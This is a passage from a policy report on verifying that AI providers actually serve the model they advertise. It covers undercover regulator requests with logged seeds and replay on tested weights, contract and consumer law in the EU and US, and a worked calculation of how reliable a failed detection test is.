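1. When evaluators test the model, they record a hash of the weights along with the precision, system prompt, safeguards and routing rules.
2. After release, the provider logs the same details for every answer, plus the sampling seed. Each day it sends the regulator a hash of the log, so it can't rewrite the log later.
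3. The regulator's staff open ordinary accounts, send ordinary requests and save the answers.
4. Some weeks later, the regulator identifies those requests and asks for their log entries. It then replays the answers on the tested weights with the recorded seeds.

The last step, replay, is the most important because it connects the tested weights to text that a customer received. A hash on a form shows only that a file exists, and a provider could write anything in a log. The provider must also commit to the log before it learns which requests came from the regulator, so that it can't run the right model afterwards and invent a matching record.

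The regulator could run the replay with its own software on an isolated machine at the provider's offices, so it doesn't need to take the weights away. It needs to see only its own staff's conversations, which avoids most of the privacy problem of inspecting a provider's logs.

A few hundred requests would be enough for a useful check if replay reliably exposes a substitute. If the provider substitutes 1% of requests at random, checking 300 requests gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution.

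If all 300 match, the regulator has good evidence that the provider substitutes less than about 1% of requests like those. The evidence doesn't extend to other kinds of request, so the staff should send requests from both free and paid accounts, through the app, the API and popular coding tools, and from different regions at different times of day. The accounts shouldn't be traceable to the regulator through an email address or a payment card.

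Undercover purchases are an established technique. EU law already lets consumer protection authorities buy services as a test, under a cover identity if necessary.

If the provider keeps no seeds, or numerical noise makes replay unreliable, the regulator can still compare the undercover answers statistically with answers from the tested weights. This would be weaker evidence than replay about any one answer, but stronger than a customer's test of a closed model, because the regulator would have a trusted copy and know the declared settings. Attestation is better suited to continuous checks, if the provider's hardware supports it.

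### Contracts and consumer law

Customers who believe they received the wrong model first have to show what the provider promised. Lawyers usually treat access to an AI model as a service, so product warranties are hard to apply and the contract's wording matters more, according to 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news article. A contract that names the exact release and numerical precision supports a claim much better than one that promises access to "our best models".

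Some contracts allow the provider to change models. Such a term could protect a provider that announces an upgrade, but it is a weaker defence for one that keeps billing for the old model by name, because the bill is then misleading. A business customer could ask for notice before any change, a right to audit, and, with each answer, a signed record of the hash of the model's weights.

Consumers in the EU have more protection under the Digital Content Directive, which requires a digital service to match its description in the contract. A provider can make changes beyond those needed to keep the service in conformity only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. It must also inform the consumer clearly and charge nothing extra. If the change harms the consumer more than slightly, the consumer can usually end the contract. For a continuing service, the provider must generally prove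 that the service conformed, which helps consumers, who can't see the servers. These rules don't cover business customers, who probably buy most API access.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. Its 1983 policy statement sets three conditions:

- There is a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- The people it misleads are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
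- The claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

Charging for one model and serving another appears to meet all three. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, which matters because testing the answers can't establish intent. Accurate fine print doesn't necessarily make up for a misleading headline. 商傳媒 reports that a provider that made a substitution the default and hid it deep in its documentation could be accused of using a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into a bad choice.

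A penalty is less certain, because in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of winning refunds directly in court. A first case might end with little more than an order to stop. The closest cases so far seem to concern exaggerated claims about AI products rather than switched models. In 2025, for example, the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing put it at 53% on general text, and Workado settled. A substitution case would be harder to prove, because the FTC would have to establish which model answered, not just measure how well the product worked.

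The FTC might also become involved in the White House accord because its chairman helps lead the task force that oversees the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Signing the accord creates no legal duty to test the deployed model. But if a company falsely told customers that an auditor had tested the model they were using, the statement could be deceptive.

Substitution can also make AI output harder to use as evidence in court. 商傳媒 cites US Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), on authenticating the output of a process or system, and a similar provision in India. A party that can't say which model, version or precision produced a document may struggle to satisfy such a rule.

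### What a flag is worth

A regulator or court that receives a failed test result needs to know how likely it is that the provider is dishonest. This depends on the test's error rates and on how common undisclosed substitution is.

Take a test with 3% false positives and 5% misses, the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for LLMmap on endpoints they had built themselves. Suppose one endpoint in ten is dishonest. Among 1,000 endpoints:

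| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 122 | 878 | 1,000 |

Of the 122 flagged endpoints, 95 (about 78%) are dishonest. More than one accusation in five would be wrong, even though the test correctly classifies at least 95% of honest endpoints and at least 95% of dishonest ones. A pass is more reliable here, since only 5 of the 878 endpoints that passed are dishonest.

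The 78% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 24% if only one endpoint in 100 is dishonest, which might be closer to the truth for large cloud companies. It also falls if the false-positive rate is higher on real services than in the laboratory. If one endpoint in ten is dishonest and the false-positive rate is the 5 in 16 that Fang and colleagues found, only about 25% of flags would be correct.

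If the test's errors are independent, a second flag would raise the probability that an endpoint is dishonest from 78% to 99%. But many false positives come from a lasting cause, such as an unusual system prompt, which will trigger the same flag again. Suppose such causes explain 18 of the 27 false positives and chance explains the other nine. After a second round, about 90 dishonest endpoints and 18 honest ones would have two flags, so the probability would be only 83%. A better follow-up is a different kind of test that isn't sensitive to the same settings, such as KBF's factual questions.

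The provider's reply is also evidence if the auditor can check it. A denial alone is almost worthless as evidence, because honest and dishonest providers would both issue one. A reply that names a cause, such as 8-bit weights or a particular system prompt, is more useful because the auditor can repeat the test with a reference copy set up the same way.

Suppose 60% of the honest providers flagged in the first round can give an explanation that passes this check, and 5% of the dishonest ones can. Of the 122 flagged endpoints, about 16 honest and 5 dishonest ones would then pass. The probability of dishonesty would fall from 78% to about 23% for those endpoints and rise to about 89% for the rest. Nobody has measured these two percentages, but the calculation shows why an auditor should ask for an explanation before publishing an accusation.

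In a US civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not. The 78% probability depends on an assumption about how many other providers cheat, so although it would seem to meet that standard, a court would probably want evidence about the accused provider, such as logs, invoices from its suppliers or testimony from its engineers. A failed test may be most useful as a reason to demand that evidence.

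The auditor should save the answers and finish the undercover tests before contacting the provider, which could otherwise switch back to the claimed model.
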